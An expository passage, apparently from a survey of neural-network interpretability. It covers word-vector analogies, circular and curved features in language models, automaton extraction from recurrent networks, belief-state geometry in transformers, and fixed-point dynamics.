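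These networks all had the same architecture, so the differences between tasks must come from training. Sorting doesn't require the original order, and the sorting networks had apparently discarded most of it. Architecture also affected the roles. Networks that processed digits along the branches of a tree required roles based on positions in the tree. Networks that read and wrote in both directions fitted none of the schemes, but they also copied only 83% of sequences correctly. When McCoy and colleagues combined different encoders and decoders, the decoder influenced the roles more than the encoder did.

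The results were much weaker for four networks that encoded English sentences. Treating each sentence as an unordered collection of words gave nearly as good an approximation as most schemes with positions. SPINN, a tree-based network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, showed some structure. On that task, a classifier gave the same answer for SPINN's original vectors and their approximations in 76% of cases when the approximations used tree roles, and in 58% when they used no positions. On three other tasks, the choice of roles made no marked difference for any of the encoders.

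McCoy and colleagues also tested the sentence vectors by subtraction. If words are bound to positions counted from the left, "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", because both leave "now" in third place. If positions are counted from the right, the two differences should not be equal, because adding "now" changes the position of every other word. McCoy and colleagues used equations like this, which hold under one scheme but not another, and found that the encoders were somewhat sensitive to position. They suggest that training did little to encourage greater sensitivity, because a model can do well at judging whether one sentence follows from another while ignoring word order.

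### King, man, woman and queen

The best-known example of vector subtraction in this field uses word vectors such as those from Word2Vec and GloVe. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The usual test consists of thousands of such analogies and takes the word closest to the result as the answer, but the standard code excludes the three words in the question.

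This rule can produce a correct answer by itself. Suppose "man" is (1, 1), "woman" is (1, 1.4), "king" is (5, 1) and "queen" is (5, 2). Then "king" − "man" + "woman" is (5, 1.4), which is 0.4 from "king" and 0.6 from "queen". The code excludes "king" and returns "queen". If "man" and "woman" had identical vectors, the result would be exactly the vector for "king", and the code would still return "queen" as the nearest remaining word.

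*Fair is Better than Sensational* (2019) reports that when the code was changed to allow all words, its most common failure was to return the second word of the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The restriction had also affected research on bias. Writers had cited "man is to doctor as woman is to nurse" as an example of prejudice in word vectors, but the original code could not have answered "doctor".

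*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) applied the difference between "man" and "woman" to 550 word pairs unrelated to gender. For example, "Man is to apple as woman is to what?" gave "apples". The method found the expected word for 76% of the singular-plural pairs, apparently because a plural is usually among the nearest neighbours of its singular.

*Analogies Explained* (2019) nevertheless gives a reason for the arithmetic to work. The sum is close to "queen" to the extent that "king" and "woman" together predict the same surrounding words as "man" and "queen" together. The remaining error depends on how far this equivalence fails and on statistical dependencies within each pair. In the paper's worked example, the total error was smallest for "queen". The regularity thus comes from the text, like the word classes that Finch and Chater obtained by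 counting. To test whether a difference vector represents a particular relation, an analyst should allow every word as an answer and also try the vector on unrelated pairs.

### Days of the week on a circle

Adding a fixed vector cannot express every relation. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on the unit circle, with Monday at (1, 0). Wednesday is then at (−0.22, 0.97), so moving from Monday to Wednesday means adding (−1.22, 0.97). Adding the same vector to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−2.12, 1.41), which is far outside the circle and far from Saturday, at (−0.22, −0.97). "Two days later" is a rotation, so it requires a different vector for each starting day.

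Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles of this kind in language models. They used cosine similarity to group the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned, then examined the activations that each group could reconstruct. Days of the week and months lay in order around circles in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as did the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2.

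Two unrelated one-dimensional features also fill a plane, so having two axes is not enough to make a feature two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no shift and rotation of the axes can split it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. For example, a feature for latitude and longitude could split into independent parts, and one for dog breeds could split into directions that are active one at a time. A circle cannot be split in either way. A point's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions, so the coordinates are not independent, and both are nonzero for most points. Real activations meet these definitions only to a degree, so Engels and colleagues measured how close each feature came.

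Engels and colleagues asked the models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 correctly and Mistral 7B answered 31. On similar questions about months, they answered 143 and 125 of 144 correctly. GPT-2 answered only 8 of the day questions and 10 of the month questions correctly, although it has circles too, so the presence of a circle does not show that a model can calculate with it. In the two larger models, moving a day to another point on the circle changed the answers. Engels and colleagues still think that a hidden state is a sum of features, but they deny that each feature must lie along a single direction.

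A circle also suggests that the points between two days mean something, perhaps late Monday. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" shifted Mistral's vector slightly towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (*Spokes, not a Ring*, 2026) reproduced such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that the points between days represent times. Clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much as clock times did. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push outside the circle's plane changed it by more than an hour.

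Wording that expressed uncertainty between two days did not produce vectors in the gaps between them either. For "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the vector moved towards the centre but stayed on the line through one of the two days. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. Their sensitivity measurements support this, since small changes had the least effect near the seven days. However, part of that pattern came from the model's outputs for the weekday names themselves, and the days of the week are already a discrete concept.

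The same study gives an unusually clear case of vectors that add. In web text, the vectors for any one weekday were widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues took each passage, replaced its final weekday with each of the other six, and subtracted the mean of the seven vectors from each one. The typical scatter fell from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, and seven clear clusters appeared. Within each passage, the context had mostly added the same vector to every weekday. Once that was subtracted, each weekday's vector was much the same across passages, unlike the vector for coffee in Smolensky's example.

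As Gupta and colleagues note, other research from 2026 shows that correlations in the training data can produce circles, and that a model may represent a cyclic concept as a circle without calculating with it. One of these studies, by Sheridan Feucht and colleagues, concluded that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

### Curves for continuous quantities

Smooth curves are more plausible for quantities that vary smoothly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving activations along curves for colour and temperature changed a model's descriptions gradually and predictably. (A manifold, in this literature, is a curve or surface within activation space.)

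Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had described a curve of this kind the year before, in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how a language model places line breaks in text of a fixed width, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. The vectors for successive counts lay along a one-dimensional curve that rippled through several dimensions.

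The ripples reflect a trade-off between space and accuracy. A straight line would take up only one dimension, but a line of limited length puts neighbouring counts so close together that later layers could easily confuse them. Giving each of 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would keep them well apart but take up 150 dimensions. A winding curve separates neighbours better than the line and needs far fewer than 150 dimensions. Many attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another, build the curve jointly by adding their outputs, but no single direction in it represents the count.

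A good geometric description of such a curve may still miss what the model uses. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, to a model's character counts. The helix accounted for 69% of the variation for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300. The researchers then trained small additions to the model's weights in different ways. Training on line breaking raised the fit over the shorter range from 69% to only 73%, and the model's average error was 4.6 characters. Training the activations to follow an ideal helix raised the fit to 93%, but the average error was 7.3 characters. Removing the helix from the original model's activations had little effect on line breaking within the shorter range, although errors grew as lines became wider.

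Two quantities can also combine in a way that addition does not capture. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined how language models encode the mean and the spread of the numbers they expect. Varying either one while holding the other fixed traces a separate curve of activation vectors. Adding positions on these two curves did not reproduce the vectors for combinations of mean and spread, which it would have done if the two were separate additive parts. The study covers only numerical tasks, in which researchers can vary such quantities precisely.

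Curvature matters more in some models than in others. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) separates linear from curved structure by approximating the activations near each point with flat directions, as a tangent approximates a curve. Keeping only the part of the activations along these directions improved Qwen models' results on every test. In OLMo and Llama models, it worsened performance on arithmetic problems whose activations are known to be curved. OLMo improved when the researchers kept the perpendicular part instead.

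## Reading a network's states as the states of a machine

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues compared a small recurrent network to a finite-state machine when the clusters in the network matched the nodes of the Reber grammar. Other researchers tried to write down the machine itself. Unlike a cluster tree, such a description gives the next state for every state and input, so it predicts how the network will respond to strings that nobody has tried.

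### Finite automata and sameness of state

A finite-state machine, or finite automaton, reads a string one symbol at a time. It has a fixed set of states, one of which is the start state, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and symbol. Some states are accepting states, and the automaton accepts a string if it is in one of these after the last symbol. An automaton whose rule always gives exactly one next state is deterministic. A set of strings is a regular language if some finite automaton accepts exactly those strings.

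The strings of 0s and 1s that never contain three 0s in a row are an example. An automaton for this language needs four states and starts in P:

| State | What has happened | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | the string is empty or ends in 1 | Q | P | yes |
| Q | the string ends in a single 0 | R | P | yes |
| R | the string ends in two 0s | S | P | yes |
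| S | three 0s in a row have occurred | S | S | no |

The strings "1" and "001" both lead to P, so any further input produces the same outputs after either one. This is the basis of the definition that Kolen's *Fool's Gold* takes from automata theory, in which two states are the same if and only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Q and R both accept, but they are different states because one more 0 leads from Q to an accepting state and from R to a rejecting one.

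The definition does not use distance, so two activation vectors can be far apart and count as the same state, or close together and count as different states.

### Extracting the machine

In the early 1990s Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s. In these "second-order" networks, each weight applies to the product of a hidden activation and an input activation. Only one input unit is on at a time, so each symbol in effect has its own set of weights, just as an automaton has a separate set of arrows for each symbol. The researchers read the network's answer from one of its hidden units at the end of the string.

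To extract an automaton, they first divided each hidden unit's range, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. With N units, this partitions the state space into q^N regions, so ten units with two intervals each would give 1,024.

They then recorded the transitions by feeding in each symbol from the network's initial state and noting which region the new state fell into. If the region was new, they added it to the automaton as a state and followed both symbols from there. If it was already known, they only drew an arrow to it. The first activation vector to reach a region represented the whole region from then on (Omlin and Giles, 1996, *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*). The search ended when no symbol led to a new region, and in practice it visited far fewer than q^N regions.

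Suppose that a network trained on the language above visits five regions, starting in A:

| Region | After 0 | After 1 | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | E | yes |
| B | C | E | yes |
| C | D | A | yes |
| D | D | D | no |
| E | B | E | yes |

The last step is to minimise this automaton, which has more states than it needs. We begin with two groups, the accepting regions A, B, C and E, and the rejecting region D. C needs its own group because it is the only accepting region that leads to D on a 0. B then needs its own group too, because a 0 leads from B to C but from A and E to B. A and E lead to the same regions on both symbols, so no future input can distinguish them, and we merge them. This leaves the four states P, Q, R and S.

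Giles and colleagues tested the method on a grammar they did not know. A program generated a random automaton with ten states and supplied 1,000 labelled strings. The researchers trained two networks with ten hidden units and two with six, and three of the four learned the strings. Different values of q gave different automata, many of them very large. The researchers chose the small automaton that turned up most often. It came from one of the ten-unit networks with q = 2, and from the successful six-unit network with q = 2, 3 and 4. When they looked at the program's automaton, they found it was the same as the one they had chosen.

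The trained networks made a few mistakes, usually on less than 1% of the 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols, while the extracted automaton made none. Omlin and Giles found that such networks do worse on longer strings. With eight hidden units and 1,000 training strings, the average error was 0.84% on strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.61% on strings of 100. They attributed this to hidden states that become less stable as a string gets longer.

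An automaton that outperforms its network is useful to someone who wants to know the grammar, but it describes the network wrongly wherever the two disagree. The rule for choosing among the automata also favours simple ones, and the grammar happened to be simple. A network that had learned something more complicated might have yielded the same simple automaton at one value of q and large, untidy ones at the others, which the rule would have discarded.

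### Two objections to extraction

Kolen argued that partitioning a network's state space can produce automata that do not describe the network. One of his objections concerns systems in which nearby states move apart exponentially. An example in *Fool's Gold* is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part of the result. The output is A if the number is below 1/3, B if between 1/3 and 2/3, and C if above 2/3.

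The states 0.300 and 0.301 are an example. The first goes to 0.6, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the second to 0.602, 0.204, 0.408 and 0.816. The gap doubles at every step, but the outputs stay the same for seven steps. At the eighth, the first state is at 0.8 and gives C, while the second is at 0.056 and gives A. By the definition above, they were different states from the beginning. If the second state starts ten times closer, at 0.3001, the outputs first differ at the twelfth step.

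If an extraction program puts both numbers in one region, the same input will sometimes lead from that region to one place and sometimes to another. The automaton then appears to move at random, although the underlying rule is deterministic. A finer partition delays this problem but cannot remove it.

Kolen showed the same effect in a recurrent network with three hidden units, whose output was A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from 1,000 points within a radius of 0.01. At the seventh step, the points lay on both sides of the output boundary for the first time. After 17 steps they were spreading out along a sheet, and after about 50 they covered the whole attractor, the set of states in which the network ends up. The random networks that group their states by recent inputs instead pull nearby states together. The objection therefore depends on whether a particular network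 spreads nearby states apart. Kolen's network was an illustration and was not trained on a language.

The other objection is that the observer's choice of regions can determine how complex the system appears. In one example, an observer looks at a white dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals and writes "r" when the dot is right of a dividing line and "l" when it is left. If the dot turns 50 degrees between looks, it spends three or four looks on each side, because 180/50 = 3.6. The record contains "sentences" such as rrrrlll and rrrllll. At other speeds the runs are longer or shorter, but the numbers of r's and l's in a sentence never differ by more than one.

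Kolen collected the sentences from wheels of all speeds into one language. No finite automaton can recognise it, because the automaton would have to keep count of the r's it had read, and that number has no upper limit. The language is context-free, which means that a finite automaton can recognise it if given a stack, a memory in which only the most recently added item can be removed. The automaton adds an item for each r and removes one for each l.

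If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the sentences have the form rr…cc…ll…, with nearly equal numbers of all three letters. A single stack can't check this, because matching the c's against the r's empties the stack before the l's arrive. The language is now context-sensitive, a more complex class, even though the wheel has not changed. Kolen and Jordan Pollack had argued in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* that changing the method of observation can alter both the number of states a system seems to have and its complexity class. They called this the observers' paradox.

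The spinning wheel is a less convincing argument against extraction than the diverging states. A wheel with one fixed speed and one dividing line produces at most three different sentences, which a finite automaton can easily recognise. The unlimited counting comes from pooling wheels of different speeds. Also, when a network is trained to accept or reject strings, the task determines which outputs matter. But the analyst still chooses how to partition the network's internal states, and this choice affects which automaton is extracted, since Giles and colleagues obtained many automata by varying q.

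Kolen accepted extraction as engineering, where people train a network to find an automaton and then discard the network, but he objected to treating the automaton as an explanation of the network.

### What noise guarantees

A theorem by Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, gives a condition under which the automaton does explain the network. A recurrent network that performs a finite-state computation must organise its state space to mimic the states of the minimal automaton for that computation. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network) adds that the computation must be robust, and that each state of the automaton must have its own region of state space, with some thickness and no overlap with the other regions. If a symbol leads from one state of the automaton to another, reading that symbol must take the network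 from any point in the first region to a point in the second.

The regions need thickness so that the network can tolerate noise. If small random disturbances can move the network's state anywhere within a short distance, all the points within that distance must lead to the same outputs, or the network will eventually make a mistake. For networks of this kind, the thickness also answers Kolen's objection about diverging states. Nearby points may still move apart, but every point in a region moves to the same next region, so the divergence never affects the output.

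Casey also concluded that networks with noisy states can perform only finite-state computations. The proof contained a technical error, which Casey corrected in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). Maass and Orponen similarly proved, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, that even arbitrarily small noise reduces the power of a broad class of systems, including neural networks, to that of finite automata.

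According to *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers* (Blair and Pollack, 1995), Casey's theorem means that the method of Giles and colleagues will find the automaton in any network that robustly implements one, if the partition is fine enough. An analyst still needs to know whether a given trained network robustly implements an automaton, and Blair and Pollack developed a test for this.

They let the network's behaviour determine the partition. They start with the output unit's division of the state space into accepting and rejecting points, then repeatedly split each piece according to which pieces its points move to on a 0 and on a 1. Each round separates points whose outputs first differ one symbol later than in the previous round. If a round produces no new pieces, the pieces satisfy the definition of states, and the resulting automaton matches the network exactly. If the network is not a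 finite automaton, the splitting never ends.

On a computer the test always ends, because the program has to represent the state space as a finite grid of points. So Blair and Pollack ran it on two grids, 200 by 200 and 500 by 500. The network is probably a finite automaton if the number of states is about the same on both grids, and probably not if the number is much larger on the finer one.

They applied the test to networks with two hidden units, trained on the seven Tomita languages, a standard set of small regular languages over two symbols. The fourth consists of all strings without three 0s in a row.

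| Network | States, coarse grid | States, fine grid | States in Tomita's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Language 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| Language 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| Language 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| Language 4, trained longer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Language 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| Language 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| Language 6, trained longer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Language 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

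All of these networks classified their training strings correctly, but for five of the seven languages the network was apparently not a finite automaton when it first did so. The networks for languages 4 and 6 became finite automata with more training, but those for languages 2, 3 and 7 still had not after 10,000 passes through the training strings. Blair and Pollack point out that a finite set of strings is compatible with infinitely many languages, and that the regular ones, which are simple for automata, may not be the simplest for a network.

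The network for language 4 changed abruptly. It had 2,564 states on the fine grid after 371 passes and four after the next pass, the same four as in Tomita's automaton, although the weights had moved by only 0.004. An analyst could hardly have detected the change from the weights or from the accuracy on the training strings.

Clustering can fail to reveal a network's states. In the network for language 5, the activation vectors were scattered with no visible groups, yet the test extracted an automaton with seven states. Blair and Pollack stress that computations on a grid are strong evidence rather than proof, and do not claim that the method is efficient for larger networks. A grid with 500 points per unit has 250,000 points for two units and more than 60 billion for four.

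### Asking the network instead of dividing its space

Another way to avoid arbitrary partitions is to learn the automaton from the network's outputs. In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav did this with L\*, an algorithm that learns a regular language from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a string belongs to the language, and running the network on the string answers it. Following the definition of equivalent states, L\* treats two prefixes as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation that the network accepts after one prefix but rejects after the other. Once L\* has built a complete automaton, an equivalence query checks whether it matches the network. If it doesn't, L\* needs a string that the two classify differently.

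In *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) note that equivalence questions can take a lot of computation to answer. Their method avoids them by starting from an automaton that only memorises a sample of strings. Each prefix of these strings gets its own state, which accepts or rejects as the network does. For example, the string 0010 produces a chain of five states, for the empty string, 0, 00, 001 and 0010.

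The algorithm then merges two states if they are both accepting or both rejecting and the cosine similarity of their hidden vectors is very close to 1. For example, if the vector after 001 is nearly the same as the vector for the empty string, those two states merge. The row of states then contains a loop, so the automaton can process strings of any length. The last step is to minimise the automaton.

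The condition on the vectors relies on distances again, but Merrill and Tsilivis have a reason for trusting them. Hidden units of the type they used have activations between −1 and 1, and training tends to push them towards those two values. If every unit were exactly at −1 or 1, the network could only be in a finite number of states, each at a corner of the state space. With 100 units, the cosine similarity between two different corners is at most 0.98, so a threshold above 0.98 would never merge them.

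The method recovered correct automata for all seven Tomita languages from networks with 100 hidden units. Extraction became easier when training continued after the networks had reached perfect accuracy. The extra training compressed the state space into fewer distinct states. Something similar happened to Blair and Pollack's network for language 4, so two networks with the same perfect score may differ in how closely they resemble an automaton.

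### Do the clusters match the states?

Most extraction methods assume that hidden vectors belonging to the same state of the automaton lie close together. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, called this the clustering hypothesis and tested it on 59 regular languages. They trained 1,416 recurrent networks of several types and kept the 1,350 that reached at least 80% accuracy. Because they knew the minimal automaton for each language, they could label every hidden vector with the state the automaton reaches after reading the same string.

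They scored a clustering by its ambiguity, which is 0 if each cluster contains vectors from only one state and 1 if every cluster is an even mixture of all the states. Logistic regression, which receives the labels and separates the states with flat boundaries, was perfect for 91% of the networks. Clustering, which does not receive the labels, did less well. K-means was perfect for 58% of the networks when it could use eight times as many clusters as states. Its ambiguity averaged only 0.018 but reached 0.67 in the worst case.

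An ambiguity of 0 means little if there are too many clusters, because a cluster with a single vector can't be ambiguous. Mean shift produced perfect clusters for almost every network, but it sometimes divided about 2,500 vectors into as many as 1,500 clusters. K-means produced far fewer clusters. When these were perfect, the automata extracted from them were larger than necessary but could be minimised to the correct ones. The networks had thus used several clusters for some states, as the network with 15 hidden units had done for the Reber grammar.

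Ambiguity fell during training as accuracy rose, so the match between clusters and states went beyond the grouping by recent symbols that random networks already have. An extended version of the study added context-free languages, for which the clusters were much less accurate, as expected, since such a language can require infinitely many states and a finite set of clusters cannot include one for each state.

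*Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports a less favourable result even for regular languages. The researchers trained networks on about 500 such languages and tried to read the state of each language's minimal automaton from the hidden vectors. Accuracy was not very high, it fell as the automata grew, and nonlinear decoders did no better than linear ones. Accuracy improved when they merged a few of the automaton's states into "superstates". In one network, two states that could be followed by the same kinds of symbols had become practically indistinguishable.

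This is compatible with Casey's theorem, which says that a network must keep the states of the minimal automaton separate if it computes the language without error. These networks only had to reach a certain accuracy. Any two states of a minimal automaton give different outputs for some continuation, so a network that has truly merged them must misclassify some string, though perhaps a very rare one. If the network hasn't merged them, the distinction is still there in a form that the decoders missed.

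### States that are probabilities

In all these languages the string determines the state, but not in a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between a finite number of states and emits symbols along the way. An observer sees only the symbols and can at best work out how probable each state is. This list of probabilities is called a belief state. Because probabilities vary continuously, even a model with only three states can have infinitely many belief states.

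Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for belief states in small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Their main example was a process called Mess3, with three states and the letters A, B and C. Each state has a favourite letter, which it emits 77% of the time, and at each step the process stays in its current state with a probability of 0.9. Each letter has a matrix of probabilities. The matrix for A shows how likely the process is, from each state, to emit an A and end up in each of the three states:

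| | Ends in state 1 | Ends in state 2 | Ends in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starts in state 1** | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| **Starts in state 2** | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| **Starts in state 3** | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

If η is the observer's current belief, written as a row of three probabilities, and T is the matrix for the letter that has just appeared, the new belief is

η′ = ηT / (sum of the entries of ηT).

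Before any letters appear, each state has a probability of 1/3. After an A, the first entry of ηT is (0.765 + 0.0425 + 0.0425)/3 = 0.283, and each of the other two is 0.075/3 = 0.025. They add up to 0.333, the probability of seeing an A in the first place. Dividing by this sum gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). The same calculation for other strings gives:

| Letters so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
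|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| BA | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. An A moves the point towards the first corner wherever it started, so it maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself. B and C do the same near the other corners. Each further letter makes copies of these copies. The belief states for all possible strings form a fractal, a pattern that repeats itself at ever smaller scales.

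Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the next letter without telling it anything about the hidden states. They then used linear regression to find the weighted sums of its 64 final-layer activations that came closest to the correct belief states. Plotted in the triangle, these sums reproduced the fractal. The fit was still good when they ran the regression on only 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the strings, all the points collapsed to the centre, so the regression could not have produced the pattern by itself.

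The definition of sameness also explains why a network trained only to predict the next symbol would keep track of more than it needs for that one prediction. Shai and colleagues used a second process, which emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, much like the stream on which Elman trained his smallest network. If an observer knows that a group of three has just begun, the next-symbol prediction is the same whether the first bit was 0 or 1, because the second is equally likely to be either. But the third bit depends on both, so a network that had forgotten the first would fail to predict it.

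This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. The distances between the transformer's representations closely matched the distances between the belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For distances between the next-bit predictions, R² was only 0.31. The researchers found the whole pattern only by combining the activations of all the layers. By the last layer, the transformer can discard distinctions that do not affect the next bit.

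The regression shows that the belief states are linearly available in the activations, but Shai and colleagues had not tested whether the transformer computes with them. A transformer built by hand solves the exclusive-or process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task does not require a linear representation. The examples also had only three to five hidden states. A board game or a natural language would have more hidden states than the network has dimensions, so the network could contain the belief states only in compressed form.

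*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examined how a transformer produces such patterns. It combined the theory of belief states with a search for circuits, the parts of a network that carry out particular operations. A transformer processes the positions of a text in parallel, so it cannot simply apply the formula above one letter at a time, as a recurrent network could.

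X (2026) found in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* that training is often not responsible for the beliefs. X trained small transformers on a hidden Markov model with four states and six symbols, in three versions that differed in how clearly the symbols revealed the state. All the trained transformers predicted nearly as well as possible. A linear readout recovered the beliefs well, with an R² of 0.93 in the easiest version and 0.78 in the hardest. But a readout from an untrained transformer was nearly as accurate, and a readout from just the last four symbols, without any network, was as good or better.

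The fractal from Mess3 should arouse the same suspicion. Kolen's three inputs, each of which squeezed a square into one of its quarters, also generate a fractal without any learning. Shai and colleagues checked the transformer at several points during training and found that the pattern emerged gradually as the regression error fell, so training evidently contributed something. In X's case, the beliefs depended largely on the last few symbols, which even an untrained network passes on.

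X also tried to recover the hidden process itself. He grouped the activations into four clusters with k-means, counted how often each cluster followed each other one, and compared the result with the true probabilities. The error below is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical:

| Version | Trained | Untrained | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.359 |
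| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.359 |

Training made a clear difference only in the medium version. In the easy version the clusters were already there before training, and in the hard version neither network had useful ones.

The trained transformers nevertheless depended on the clusters in the easy version. When X replaced an activation vector with the centre of another cluster, the output moved towards the symbols that the other cluster's hidden state would emit. The divergence from the correct probabilities fell from 0.785 to 0.323, whereas using the centre of a wrong cluster raised it to 0.938. This fits Kolen's suspicion that training often attaches outputs to clusters that the network already has.

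The network's states need not be discrete, even when four clusters describe the process fairly well. X cites Torre and colleagues, who studied recurrent networks that imitate hidden Markov models and traced the apparently random jumps between states to continuous movement through state space. A list of clusters and transitions leaves out this movement.

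## Fixed points and stability in small recurrent networks

Dynamical analysis studies how a network's state moves through state space. The analyst keeps the input constant, treats the trained network as a rule that turns each state into the next one, and works out where the rule leads from different starting points. The vocabulary comes from the mathematics of dynamical systems, which *Dynamical Systems and Their Bifurcations* (Dercole and Rinaldi, 2011) summarises.

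### One unit that feeds back into itself

The smallest recurrent network is a single hidden unit connected to itself. Under constant input its activation follows

h(t+1) = σ(wh(t) + b),

where σ is the function 1/(1 + e^−z), w is the weight of the unit's connection to itself, and b combines the bias with the constant input. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, use w = 10 and b = −5 as an example. This unit has three fixed points, activations that the rule returns unchanged, near 0.007, 0.5 and 0.993.

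A unit that starts at exactly 0.5 stays there, but one that starts at 0.51 moves to 0.525, 0.562, 0.651, 0.818, 0.960 and 0.990. At first each step multiplies the distance from 0.5 by about 2.5, which is the slope of the rule at 0.5. For a sigmoid unit the slope at a fixed point h is wh(1 − h), so here it is 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5. At the two outer points the slope is only about 0.07, so a small disturbance nearly disappears in one step. A fixed point attracts nearby states if the absolute value of the slope is below 1 and repels them if it is above 1. The outer points are therefore attractors and 0.5 is a repeller.

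The repeller also divides the attractors' basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to each attractor. The unit settles near 0.007 if it starts below 0.5 and near 0.993 if it starts above, so it can store one bit.

If the slope is negative, the activation jumps from one side of the fixed point to the other at each step. Setting b to −w/2 keeps a fixed point at 0.5 for any weight, with a slope of w/4, which makes different weights easy to compare:

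| Self-weight w | Slope at 0.5 | Activations, starting from 0.60 | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.60, 0.55, 0.52, 0.51, 0.51 | approaches 0.5 from one side |
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.60, 0.73, 0.91, 0.98, 0.99 | moves away to another fixed point |
| −3 | −0.75 | 0.60, 0.43, 0.56, 0.46, 0.53 | approaches 0.5, alternating sides |
| −10 | −2.5 | 0.60, 0.27, 0.91, 0.02, 0.99 | moves away, alternating sides |

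In the last row, the unit ends up alternating forever between 0.007 and 0.993. A loop of states like this is a limit cycle, and this one is also an attractor. In *Learning to predict a context-free language*, Bodén, Wiles and colleagues list the same four behaviours for a single sigmoid unit.

A small change in the weight can produce a different kind of behaviour, which is called a bifurcation. As w goes from −3 to −10, a bifurcation occurs at w = −4, where the slope is exactly −1. The alternation dies out when w is between −3 and −4, but continues indefinitely when w is between −4 and −10. Another bifurcation occurs at w = 4, where two attractors with a repeller between them replace the single attractor.

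### A saddle between two attractors

In a network with several units, the Jacobian takes the place of the slope. Multiplying a small disturbance by the Jacobian gives the disturbance one step later. Each step multiplies a disturbance along an eigenvector by that eigenvector's eigenvalue. The fixed point attracts nearby states if every eigenvalue has a magnitude below 1. If some magnitudes are above 1 and others below, it is a saddle, which repels along some directions and attracts along others. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and make the state spiral.

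Some models change continuously instead of in steps. Their equations give the velocity of each variable, and a fixed point is a state where every velocity is zero. A disturbance along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes in proportion to e^(λt), which shrinks if λ is negative. The fixed point is therefore an attractor if every eigenvalue has a negative real part.

Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box*, illustrate this with two equations, where the prime stands for velocity:

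x₁′ = (1 − x₁²)x₂

x₂′ = x₁/2 − x₂

The second velocity is zero when x₂ is half of x₁. The first is then zero only if x₁ is 0, 1 or −1, so the fixed points are (0, 0), (1, ½) and (−1, −½). The Jacobian is

```
 −2x₁x₂    1 − x₁²
   1/2       −1
```

At the origin, the top row of the Jacobian becomes 0 and 1, and the eigenvalues solve λ² + λ − ½ = 0, giving approximately 0.37 and −1.37. One is positive and the other negative, so the origin is a saddle. At each of the other two fixed points, both eigenvalues are −1, so those points are attractors.

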